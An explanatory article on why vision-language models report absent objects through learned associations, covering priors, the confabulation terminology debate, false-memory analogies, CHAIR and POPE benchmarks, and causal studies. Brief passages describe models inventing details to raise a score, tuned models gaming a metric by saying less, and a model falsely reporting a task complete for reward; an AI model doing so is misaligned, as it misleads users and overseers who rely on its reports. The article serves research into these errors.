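# How learned associations put absent objects and facts into AI models' reports

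## What does it mean for a model to report what usually goes with a scene?

AI models that describe pictures sometimes name things the pictures do not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that captioned a photograph of broccoli on a plate "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The paper compares this caption with the output of two simpler models. One, which predicted objects from the image alone, listed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other, which predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, suggested fork, spoon and bowl. The captioning system therefore seems to have predicted "fork" from the preceding words rather than from the image.

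Researchers use the term *object hallucination* for a claim that an image contains an object it does not. The fork belongs to a narrower class, the *association-driven error*, which is a false detail that a model reports because it usually accompanies something in the input. Forks and plates of food have a high *co-occurrence*, meaning they often appear together in the data from which the model learned. The problem is easiest to notice in pictures, but it also occurs elsewhere. A model that summarises a patient's notes may add the drug that doctors usually prescribe for that diagnosis. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may report the confirmation message that usually follows the step it took, even though no message appeared. People often ask for such reports because they have no time to look at the input themselves, which makes it hard for them to catch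 the false detail.

### How a vision-language model writes a caption

A *vision-language model* is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures in text. In a common design, the image encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each one, a list of numbers representing what the patch and its surroundings look like. A second, much smaller network, called the projection, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the converted vectors like a few hundred extra words placed before the user's question.

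The language model processes the whole sequence, and its last part, the *output layer*, turns the resulting internal state into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. (A token is a word or a piece of one. Some researchers suspect the output layer of being where association-driven errors arise.) If z(w) is the logit of token w, the model gives that token the probability

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

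where the sum runs over all tokens v. The system picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By the time the broccoli caption reached its last word, the input therefore consisted of the picture plus "A plate of food with broccoli and a". The 2018 captioner used an older kind of network, but it too wrote one word at a time from both sources. Nothing in the procedure marks which source a given word owes more to.

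The words already written strongly influence what the model writes next because of how it is trained. Developers train the language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and they penalise it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that 60 of 100 training captions that begin "A kitchen with a stove and a" continue with "sink". A model that can't see the pictures gets its lowest average penalty by giving "sink" a probability of 0.6. Such an expectation, formed from text and training alone, is a *language prior*.

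When developers later add pictures to training, a picture improves the model's prediction only where it changes that prediction. Most photographs of kitchens match what the model would predict without them, so training puts little pressure on it to check the image. Captions also rarely mention what is missing, so few photographs of a kitchen without a sink come with the words "no sink". Consistent with this, Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that when a model's caption included a sink that wasn't in the picture, the word "kitchen" often came before it.

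### The sink in the kitchen

A small calculation shows what is reasonable in this behaviour and what is not. All its numbers are illustrative. Say that nine kitchens in ten have a sink, so that the odds before anyone looks at the photograph are 9 to 1. The photograph is dim, and the counter looks bare. An image like that is five times as likely from a kitchen without a sink as from a kitchen with one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

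9/1 × 1/5 = 9/5.

Odds of 9 to 5 mean the probability of a sink is 9/14, or about 64%, even though the image on its own is evidence against one. If the same bare counter were in an office, where the prior odds of a sink are 1 to 99, the odds would fall to 1 to 495, or a probability of about 0.2%. A system that reports whatever is more likely than not will therefore report a sink in the kitchen but not in the office, even though the image evidence is identical.

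Logits can combine in much the same way. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, so the effects of the context and the image on that difference add up, as log odds do in Bayes' rule (2.2 for the kitchen, minus 1.6 for the bare counter). A real model does not do this sum exactly. Underweighting the image is an error in itself, and if the model treats evidence of 5 to 1 against the sink as though it were 2 to 1, its probability for the sink rises from 64% to 82%.

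If the model calculates correctly, it is right to use its prior and arrive at 64%. Nine of every fourteen kitchens that yield such a photograph have a sink, so a sink is the better guess. But the caption "A kitchen with a stove and a sink" presents this inference as an observation. It omits both the 64% and the fact that the photograph was evidence against a sink. A reader who already knows that kitchens usually have sinks will take the caption for fresh evidence and count the same prior twice. If she starts with odds of 9 to 1 and treats the caption as evidence worth 10 to 1, she arrives at 90 to 1, or 99%, when the right answer is 64%.

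The caption's mention of a sink lacks *grounding*, meaning that it does not depend on the evidence it claims to describe. An ungrounded statement can still be true. There may well be a sink behind the photographer, in which case the caption is right about the kitchen but wrong about the photograph. For summaries and reports, the corresponding term is *faithfulness*, which means that the text says only what its source supports, whatever is true in the world. A model can use the same prior without misleading anyone if it presents the sink as an expectation, as in "the counter looks bare, though a kitchen would normally have a sink."

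### Other routes to the same false sentence

Learned association is one of several processes that can make a model mention a sink that isn't in the image, and the caption alone doesn't show which one did. In principle, we can tell them apart by asking what change would remove the sink from the caption.

Misperception is an error in reading the picture. A steel tray on the counter may look so much like a sink that the image encoder represents it as one, and a sharper photograph would correct the error. If the model reported a sink because of association, the sink would disappear from the report if the same counter stood in an office. Rohrbach and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with their comparison in the broccoli case. An error shared with the image-only model points to misperception, and one shared with the text-only model points to the language prior. The comparison is not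 always decisive, and "bowl" was on both models' lists. An image model can also learn associations from photographs, such as those in which forks lie next to plates, and the resulting errors will look like misperception.

Guessing, by contrast, comes from what training and scoring reward. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a commonly cited explanation: training objectives reward a fluent answer over a well-judged refusal to answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I can't tell", any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than c/(1+c). The guess of "sink", at 64%, is worth making if a wrong answer loses one point, where the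 threshold is one half, but not if it loses three, where the threshold is three quarters. Reward and association often work together, with the reward explaining why the model answers at all and the association explaining why it says "sink" rather than "aquarium".

For a false report to be deliberate, the model's internal state would have to represent the sink as absent, and the report would have to serve some end, such as earning a reward for saying that an installation is complete. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper on spotting wrong answers, separates cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward from other errors for this reason. Removing the reward should stop the lie, but an error caused by association would persist because it doesn't depend on the reward. This is probably the most important distinction for anyone supervising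 an AI system, and a single false report isn't enough to show which kind of error occurred.

### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object to using the word for language models, because models have no sensory experiences to be mistaken about and the word suggests consciousness. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive, though they grant that fewer people understand it. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, patients who confabulate fill gaps in memory with statements they believe, which is also called "honest lying". For example, a patient asked who the forty-fourth president of the United States was names the wrong person instead of admitting ignorance. The fork fits this pattern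 fairly well. It is a *confabulated detail*, a specific, plausible, false detail stated as fact with no intent to deceive.

*Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the value of such outputs, adds that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness than "hallucination", though it acknowledges that both terms come from psychiatry and are anthropomorphic. The US standards agency, NIST, also uses "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines the term broadly as confidently stated but false content, and includes output that diverges from the input. It attributes confabulation to the design of generative models, which approximate the statistical distribution of their training data.

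The usage remains unsettled. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred a third word, "fabrication". They themselves use "confabulation" only for confident errors that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If some variant of the question produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They suggest that associations in the immediate context can cause this kind of error by dominating next-token prediction.

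The semantic entropy paper uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. By Kim and colleagues' test, a wrong answer to that question would be a semantic illusion. Anyone comparing confabulation rates between papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

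### Word lists and the memory analogy

The idea that one thing activates its associates comes from the psychology of memory. Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, described concepts as nodes in a network, with activation spreading from each concept to related ones. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a 1959 experiment by James Deese that shows how this could produce a false memory, and the design is now named after all three. Students heard lists of words such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, which are all associates of "sleep", a word left off the list. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered after each, under instructions not to guess. They wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, and any other word that wasn't on the list for only 14%.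 In a second experiment, 30 new students heard 15-word lists and recalled the missing word 55% of the time, compared with 47% for words from the middle of the list. Many later said they remembered hearing the missing word, rather than just feeling sure it had been on the list. Deese had found that the more readily the listed words bring the missing word to mind, the more often people falsely recall it, with a correlation of .87.

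The parallel with the fork is that several related items together suggest an absent one, which the person or system then reports as confidently as the rest. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which compares model errors with human psychopathology, finds that the two are similar in observable behaviour, in that both show gap-filling and a pull towards coherence, but that their underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. One easily tested difference is that the students no longer had the list when they began to write, whereas a language model normally has the list in its input while it answers.

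Models do much better than people under those conditions. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave the test to six open models. The three larger ones accepted at most about 1% of the missing words, compared with 70% for people, although one small model accepted 20%. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the missing words and 5.3% of other unstudied words, while two small open models accepted no missing words.

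The human pattern reappears when a system keeps the meaning of the list but not the list itself. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested a search system that stores each word as a vector, with related meanings close together. It accepts any word similar enough to what it has stored. The system accepted 58.3% of the missing words, while a language model with the list in view accepted none. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports the same 58.3% and compares it with the human figure of 55%. The match is less close than it appears, because the 55% is for free recall. On the recognition test, which is closer to what a similarity threshold does, Roediger and McDermott's students accepted the missing words 72% to 81% of the time.

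Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, produced the contrast within single models. Their hybrid models carry earlier text forward both in a store where each token remains available for lookup and in a compressed state of fixed size. Six intact models never accepted the missing word. When the researchers deleted the store and kept only the compressed state, the models accepted it 29% to 99% of the time, and accepted unrelated absent words far less often. Some of these errors probably come from removing part of the model at all, since three of the six also accepted 29% to 60% of the missing words when they kept only the store.

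A photograph may be closer to the compressed case than to the word list. A model can check whether "sleep" was on a list by looking for the token, but no token in a photograph spells "sink", so the model has to use vectors that represent a counter, a stove and other parts of a kitchen to infer that there is no sink.

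## How are invented objects counted, and how common are they?

Anyone who wants to count invented objects first needs a reliable list of what each photograph contains. Most researchers take theirs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked every object from 80 classes, such as person, bench, fork and sink. In 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues used these labels to build CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which is still a standard measure for captions. One version counts objects and the other counts captions:

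CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

In the paper's example, a system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. "Woman" counts as the class person, so the caption mentions three objects, one of them absent, and CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIRs is 1.00 because the only caption in the sample mentions an absent object. Another system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored zero on both.

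A list of synonyms assigns words such as "player" to one of the 80 classes, and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the annotators' labels or the captions that people wrote for the photograph. The labels cover dining tables but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "table", and people who write captions leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that, with only one of the two sources, the measure counted some real objects as invented.

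Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from the captioning systems of 2018 contained an invented object. Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of the invented objects, and the dining table was the most common for nearly every system. On average, the invented object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption, late enough that earlier words could have prompted it.

### Scores that favour plausible wording

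Developers at the time mostly judged captions by CIDEr and similar metrics, which compare a caption's wording with human-written captions of the same photograph. In one example, a caption with an invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while an accurate one scored 0.54. A caption can score well despite a wrong noun if enough of its other words match the human captions.

Some developers used reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr scores directly. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five systems trained the usual way, by predicting the next word, with versions trained to maximise CIDEr.

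| System | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | Captions with an invented object, ordinary training | Captions with an invented object, trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

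CIDEr rose in every case, but three of the five systems also invented objects more often, and TopDown's rate went from 8.4% to 13.6%. The researchers suspect that CIDEr penalises inventions too lightly. If so, the incentive resembles the one for guessing in an exam, since adding a bench to a caption can raise the expected score when people's captions for park scenes often mention one, even if the model has no evidence of a bench. When another captioner learned to write text that a second network could not tell from human captions, its share of captions with inventions fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, but its CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3.

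Rohrbach and colleagues also blocked TopDown from writing the name of any absent object. For a photograph of a bed, this removed an invented cat from the caption, but the caption's CIDEr score dropped from 69.7 to 52.5. Blocking the invented word also changed the words after it 47.3% of the time. One invented object can lead to another, as when mentioning an absent cat led the model to mention an absent chair.

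### Signs that the words drove the errors

The comparison with an image-only and a text-only model, which suggested that the fork in the broccoli caption came from language, also gives two scores that can be computed across many captions. The text-only model ranks every possible next word, and *language consistency* is one divided by the rank of the word the captioner chose. An invented "fork" scores 1 if it was the text-only model's first guess and 0.1 if it was the tenth. *Image consistency* is the probability the image-only model assigned to the object.

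Rohrbach and colleagues removed TopDown's components one at a time and scored each version. The more objects a version invented, the closer its errors were to the text-only model's guesses and the further they were from the image-only model's. One captioner's errors agreed more with the text-only model at the start of training and more with the image-only model towards the end, which suggests that it learned fluent wording before it learned to use the picture.

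Another test used a version of the data in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never occurred together in the training captions. TopDown invented an object in 11.3% of captions on this split, compared with 8.4% on the usual one, and the simpler FC did so in 21.3%, compared with 15.4%. We would expect these increases if the systems had learned which objects go together, but changing the training and test data could also raise errors for other reasons. One system invented objects less often on the new pairs, in 6.2% of captions compared with 7.4%, but its object detector had been trained on images from the test set.

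### POPE and its three kinds of absent object

Captions grew much longer once developers joined image encoders to large language models, and CHAIR became harder to interpret. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five open models with two similar requests. 32.7% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object when it was asked for "a short caption", compared with 62.7% when it was asked for "a brief description", and the average length rose from 64 words to 91. The same change in wording raised mPLUG-Owl's figure from 25.4% to 76.8%.

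Length alone can produce a large difference in CHAIRs. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others. A caption with three objects then has a 14% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance, while CHAIRi stays at 5%. But LLaVA's CHAIRi rose as well, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so a larger share of the objects in its longer captions was invented.

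Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

- *Random* sampling draws them by chance from the classes missing from the photograph.
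- *Popular* sampling takes the missing classes that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- *Adversarial* sampling takes the missing classes that most often co-occur with the objects in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen scene.

The adversarial set was based on a count of the objects that models invent in captions. In photographs with a dining table, on average 56% to 66% of the objects that four models invented were among the ten classes that most often appear with dining tables. Those ten are an eighth of the 80 classes, so the inventions were far from evenly spread. Part of this is because some objects are common overall, as people and chairs appear with almost everything. Across all photographs, the ten most frequent classes accounted for 42% to 55% of inventions. Separating the effect of co-occurrence from that of overall frequency requires edited images, such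 as those in the later benchmark Causal-HalBench.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, shows the pattern most clearly. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of the absent objects in the random set, 31% in the popular set and 45% in the adversarial set. Its answers about objects that were present hardly changed across the three sets.

For three of the other models, the same comparison is nearly worthless, because they answered "yes" to almost everything. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A program that always answers "yes" has a precision of one half and a recall of 1, so

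F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and had an F1 of 67.0 out of 100. A program with no access to the image would get the same score. A model with this bias toward "yes" affirms absent objects of every kind, including ones unrelated to the scene, so F1 should be read together with the share of "yes" answers.

### Wrong labels and misread answers

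Every POPE score depends on the MSCOCO labels being right. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) reported a plate labelled "bowl", and a table holding only a bag that even people could not confidently call a dining table. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) then had two human labellers check all 500 photographs. Of the questions officially answered "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had marked parsley as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle. Of the questions answered "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer because annotators had missed something small or half hidden, such as a person behind glass. Another 4.3% were ambiguous because the answer depended on how the object is defined, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

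The corrections had different effects on the three sets. In the random set, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the original labels had counted mistakes such as taking parsley for broccoli as correct. In the adversarial set, the number fell slightly. Objects that usually accompany a scene are more likely to be present but overlooked, and Neuhaus and Hein found that 2.2% of the "no" labels in the adversarial set were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous, against 0.3% and 1.3% in the random set. Some apparent association-driven errors were therefore correct reports. This can't explain most of InstructBLIP's increase of 28 percentage points, because the doubtful questions in the adversarial set would account for fewer than ten points even if the model had answered "yes" to all of them.

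Correcting the labels changed the rankings more than the totals. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 open-weight models by average F1 on the old labels but tenth on the corrected ones. Many of the models also scored above 90% on both present and absent objects, which leaves POPE little room to distinguish good models. Some later work, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), has adopted the corrected labels.

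Even the method of reading "yes" or "no" from a model can distort its score. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that ignores the written answer and compares the logits of two tokens, lower-case "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, starts its answers with capitalised tokens that include a preceding space, so the shortcut compared two tokens that the model never produced in 9,000 questions. On the adversarial set, the shortcut counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". For identical answers, F1 was 76.1 with the shortcut and 82.2 with the right tokens. Jayakumar and Thilak also surveyed six papers on reducing hallucination, and in five of them the improvement on the adversarial set was smaller than this 6.1-point gap. None of the six states how it read the answers, so readers can't tell from the papers whether the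 problem affects them.

### Saying less and erring less

The list of 80 classes severely limits what CHAIR can measure. Chandeliers aren't one of the classes, so mentioning one that isn't in the photograph doesn't affect a caption's CHAIR score. Neither does getting a real object's colour wrong or miscounting the people. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of tools that look for errors in captions, has separate categories for mistakes about attributes, numbers, written text, relations, locations and directions. CHAIR and POPE both start from a photograph, so neither can detect when a model describes an image the user forgot to attach.

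CHAIR also doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out. A model can therefore lower its score by naming only the objects it is most confident about, without getting better at recognizing what is in the picture. This makes claims of progress hard to judge, though whether it is a fault depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired people preferred fuller captions and others preferred more accurate ones.

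In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions that developers had tuned to hallucinate less by training on preferences between better and worse answers. All four had a lower CHAIRi than the original, but they also named fewer of the objects that were present (65.1% to 76.2%, compared with 80.5% for the original). F1, which takes both into account, did not improve significantly for any of them.

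Lee then tested how much of the gain the original model could achieve just by stopping sooner. A caption ends when the model generates a special end marker, so raising that marker's logit by a constant shortens captions without any training. RLAIF-V, the tuned model with the largest gain, had cut CHAIRi by 11 points, from 14.4% to 3.4%. When the original model stopped early enough to name the same share of present objects as RLAIF-V, its CHAIRi fell to about 7.7%, a drop equal to 61% of RLAIF-V's gain. For three of the four tuned models, on two sets of 500 photographs, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain. The rest of the gain seems to be real, since it remains when both models name the same share of the objects present.

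Comparing captions of equal length would not have revealed most of this, because the tuned models still wrote 75 to 93 words per caption, compared with 90 for the original. They filled the space by mentioning the same objects again. Such repetition also lowers the CHAIRi score, which counts every mention. In the original model's captions, 14.4% of mentions were of absent objects, but the figure is 26.4% if each object is counted once per caption.

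### Leading models in 2026

All the figures so far come from the captioners of 2018 or from open-weight models, most of them small. CHAIR and POPE results published in 2026 often still come from such models. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), for example, uses LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which all date from 2023. A CHAIRi of 14% is therefore not a measurement of a current commercial model's error rate. Recent tests of leading models measure other things, and none of those below gives a rate of invented objects in ordinary captions.

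The most recent benchmark is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across the variants and repeated tries, the five averaged 85.8%. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, from a model that Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

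Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Reading pictures is therefore still a weak point for models that have nearly mastered the rest of the exam. But the 73% includes errors such as miscounting real objects, so it doesn't measure how often models invent them. The sample is also biased by design, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. Results for the same abilities are very different with another selection of questions. On *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which requires careful scanning and counting, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people solved 96.1%.

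Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, test association more directly. They asked 29 models about sets of two to ten photographs, and some questions concern an absent object that usually accompanies the objects shown. The two best models, both from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.4% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5, with 63.1%. The average was 36.1%. These totals do not show how often a model invented something, because they include questions about number, colour and position, and many wrong answers consist of choosing the wrong photograph.

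The most direct way to test for invented objects is to remove something expected from a picture. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that results from small models can overstate the problem for leading ones, so they concentrated on large recent models. They edited an essential part out of 118 pictures of familiar objects and asked the models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the unedited pictures, ten models correctly reported the part as visible 93% to 98% of the time. On the edited pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "not visible" in 75.4% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 44.1%.

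The test deliberately uses unusual pictures. Almost every real photograph of an aeroplane shows one with engines, so a model that relies on that pattern will seldom be wrong in ordinary use. The test measures what happens when the pattern fails. The ranking also depends on what counts as an invention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest correct answers of the ten models, but most of its wrong answers were "hard to see". It classified the missing part as clearly visible in only 16.1% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten, compared with 22.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.4% for GPT-5.2.

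## How much of the error do co-occurrence patterns cause?

Models tend to invent objects that suit the scene, but misperception or a bias towards "yes" can produce the same errors, so this alone doesn't show that association caused them. The early evidence is correlational. Later studies compare errors with and without an associated object, and the share of errors that disappears without it ranges from 2% to 96%. Much of that range arises because the studies change different things.

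### Correlations in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues' comparison of captions with a text-only model's guesses was correlational, as was a prominent later study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023). The researchers looked for features that distinguish invented objects from real ones, mainly in descriptions by MiniGPT-4, a small open model from the same year. They found that invented objects often co-occur with the other objects in the caption, that the model gives them a low probability, and that they come late in the text.

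Their measure of co-occurrence for two objects a and b is

|S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|),

where S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a. If 1,000 descriptions mention a fork, 3,000 mention a plate and 800 mention both, the measure is 800/4,000, or 0.2. It is zero for objects that never appear together and one half for objects that always do. A caption's score adds up this measure over every pairing of an invented object with another object in the caption. In descriptions of 5,000 photographs, captions with invented objects tended to have higher scores.

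This result is weaker than it looks. The sum includes only pairs with an invented object, so a caption without one scores zero, and each further invention raises the score even if the objects are barely related. The paper reports that, depending on the model, 10.6% to 29.5% of captions with at least average scores contained an invented object. Under the printed formula, all of them would have to contain one, so the researchers must have calculated the score differently, at least for that comparison.

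Zhou and colleagues also offer a theorem. It considers two objects that appear together in a share ρ of the training examples, and concludes that lowering ρ lowers the model's error rate. But the error rate in the proof simplifies to

Φ(−a / √(a + 2κ/ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a measures how clearly the two objects' features stand out, and κ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples. This expression gets smaller as ρ rises, which is the opposite of what the theorem needs.

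The other two features, uncertainty and late position, each have more than one possible explanation. Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. If the model gives "sink" a probability of 0.6 after "A kitchen with a stove and a", the uncertainty is 0.5. At a probability of 0.05, it is 3.0. A strong association should therefore produce confident errors, yet most invented objects were in the uncertain range. Perhaps the model recognised little in that part of the picture, or perhaps several associated words, such as fork, knife and spoon, shared the probability. Association could explain late position, because a longer caption contains more words that can suggest another object. But the model may also name the large, obvious objects first and then have only small or half-hidden ones left.

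Similar doubts apply to co-occurrence itself. The objects that usually accompany a scene are often small, and some are present but missing from the labels, as Neuhaus and Hein found when they checked POPE. Either problem could make co-occurrence correlate with apparent invention, even if the model had learned no associations.

### Photographs with and without the usual companion

A more direct approach is to ask about the same absent object in photographs with and without its usual companion. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) automated this for most of the MSCOCO classes. GPT-4 proposed up to 32 companions for each class. For each companion, an object detector ranked photographs without the target object by how clearly they showed the companion. The researchers then asked models whether they could see the target in the top 100 and bottom 100 photographs. For LLaVA, the strongest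 cue for an absent bird was a bird feeder.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes" in 11.2% of cases when the companion was present and 1.4% when it was absent. For Qwen 3.5, a small open model from 2026, the rates were 6.8% and 0.3%. Across the five models tested, the lower rates imply that removing the companion would eliminate 79% to 96% of the wrong answers given when it was present.

These figures run high for two reasons. First, Hosseini and colleagues kept only the companion with the largest gap for each class, so the results describe each object's strongest cue, and choosing the largest of many noisy gaps exaggerates its size. The gaps did still exceed those from a random baseline. Second, the two groups contain different photographs, and a garden with a feeder is more likely than a car park to contain a blurred bird that the annotators missed. The researchers dropped keyboards, dining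 tables and sports balls because annotators had so often left them unlabelled, but other classes probably have the same problem to a lesser degree.

In a further experiment, they deleted the image patches showing the object from photographs that contained it. Three open models reported the deleted object in 35% to 40% of MSCOCO photographs with a strong companion and in 15% to 16% of those without one. With the object held constant, the companion more than doubled the error rate. But the deletion also raised errors where the companion was absent, perhaps because models are rarely given photographs with a hole in them, or because the hole has the shape of the object.

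### Replacing a skier with a bear

Editing one object out of a photograph keeps most of the scene the same. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, built a benchmark on this idea and drew a causal diagram to explain it. The diagram has four variables: the image X, the question Q, the model's answer Y, and the co-occurrence bias C, meaning the patterns of which objects appear together in the training data. Its arrows are

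C → X, C → Y, X → Y and Q → Y.

The bias affects the image because photographs of people on snow often also show skis. It affects the answer because the model has learned to associate such people with skis. A variable C that influences both is a *confounder*. It connects the image X and the answer Y along the path X ← C → Y, so the model can answer correctly or incorrectly without checking the image for skis.

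Xu and colleagues try to block this path with a *counterfactual image*, an image edited so that one object is removed or replaced while the rest stays the same. In causal notation, the effect of the edit is

E[Y | do(X = X_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q],

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and do(X = X_cf) means that the researchers set the image themselves instead of taking it as it comes.

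One of their photographs shows a person with a backpack on skis. The program selects the person to replace and the skis to keep, because skis often appear with people. It then lists objects that rarely appear with skis, and Google's Gemini model chooses one that suits the space, here a bear. Gemini also writes a description of the new scene. Another model outlines the person, and an image generator fills a slightly enlarged outline with a bear. After discarding poor results by hand, the researchers had 1,387 edited images from 757 originals, with 9,709 yes-or-no questions.

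The questions concern the unchanged object (skis), the inserted object (bear) and two absent objects that often accompany the one replaced (such as a snowboard). Three metrics summarise the answers:

CAC = accuracy on skis in the original − accuracy on skis in the edited image

AAC = accuracy on the snowboard in the edited image − accuracy on the snowboard in the original

CHR = 1 − accuracy on the bear in the edited image

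CAC and AAC stand for the change in accuracy on contextual and absent objects. CHR stands for "counterfactual object hallucination rate", but it counts bears that the model fails to report, so only AAC measures invented objects.

The table gives the results as error rates. The third column shows what share of the wrong "yes" answers about absent objects disappeared after the swap.

| Model | Wrong "yes" about absent objects, original → edited | Share removed | Unchanged object missed, original → edited | Inserted object missed |
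|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 18.9% → 17.8% | 6% | 9.1% → 13.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% → 5.0% | 4% | 17.2% → 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% → 14.6% | 41% | 9.0% → 14.4% | 7.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% → 19.1% | 13% | 10.2% → 13.4% | 14.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% → 20.5% | 26% | 11.1% → 13.9% | 29.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% → 6.0% | 5% | 18.2% → 22.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% → 1.9% | 21% | 30.0% → 31.8% | 27.3% |
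| GPT-4o | 9.0% → 7.5% | 17% | 20.9% → 24.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% → 12.3% | 2% | 18.1% → 26.2% | 21.4% |

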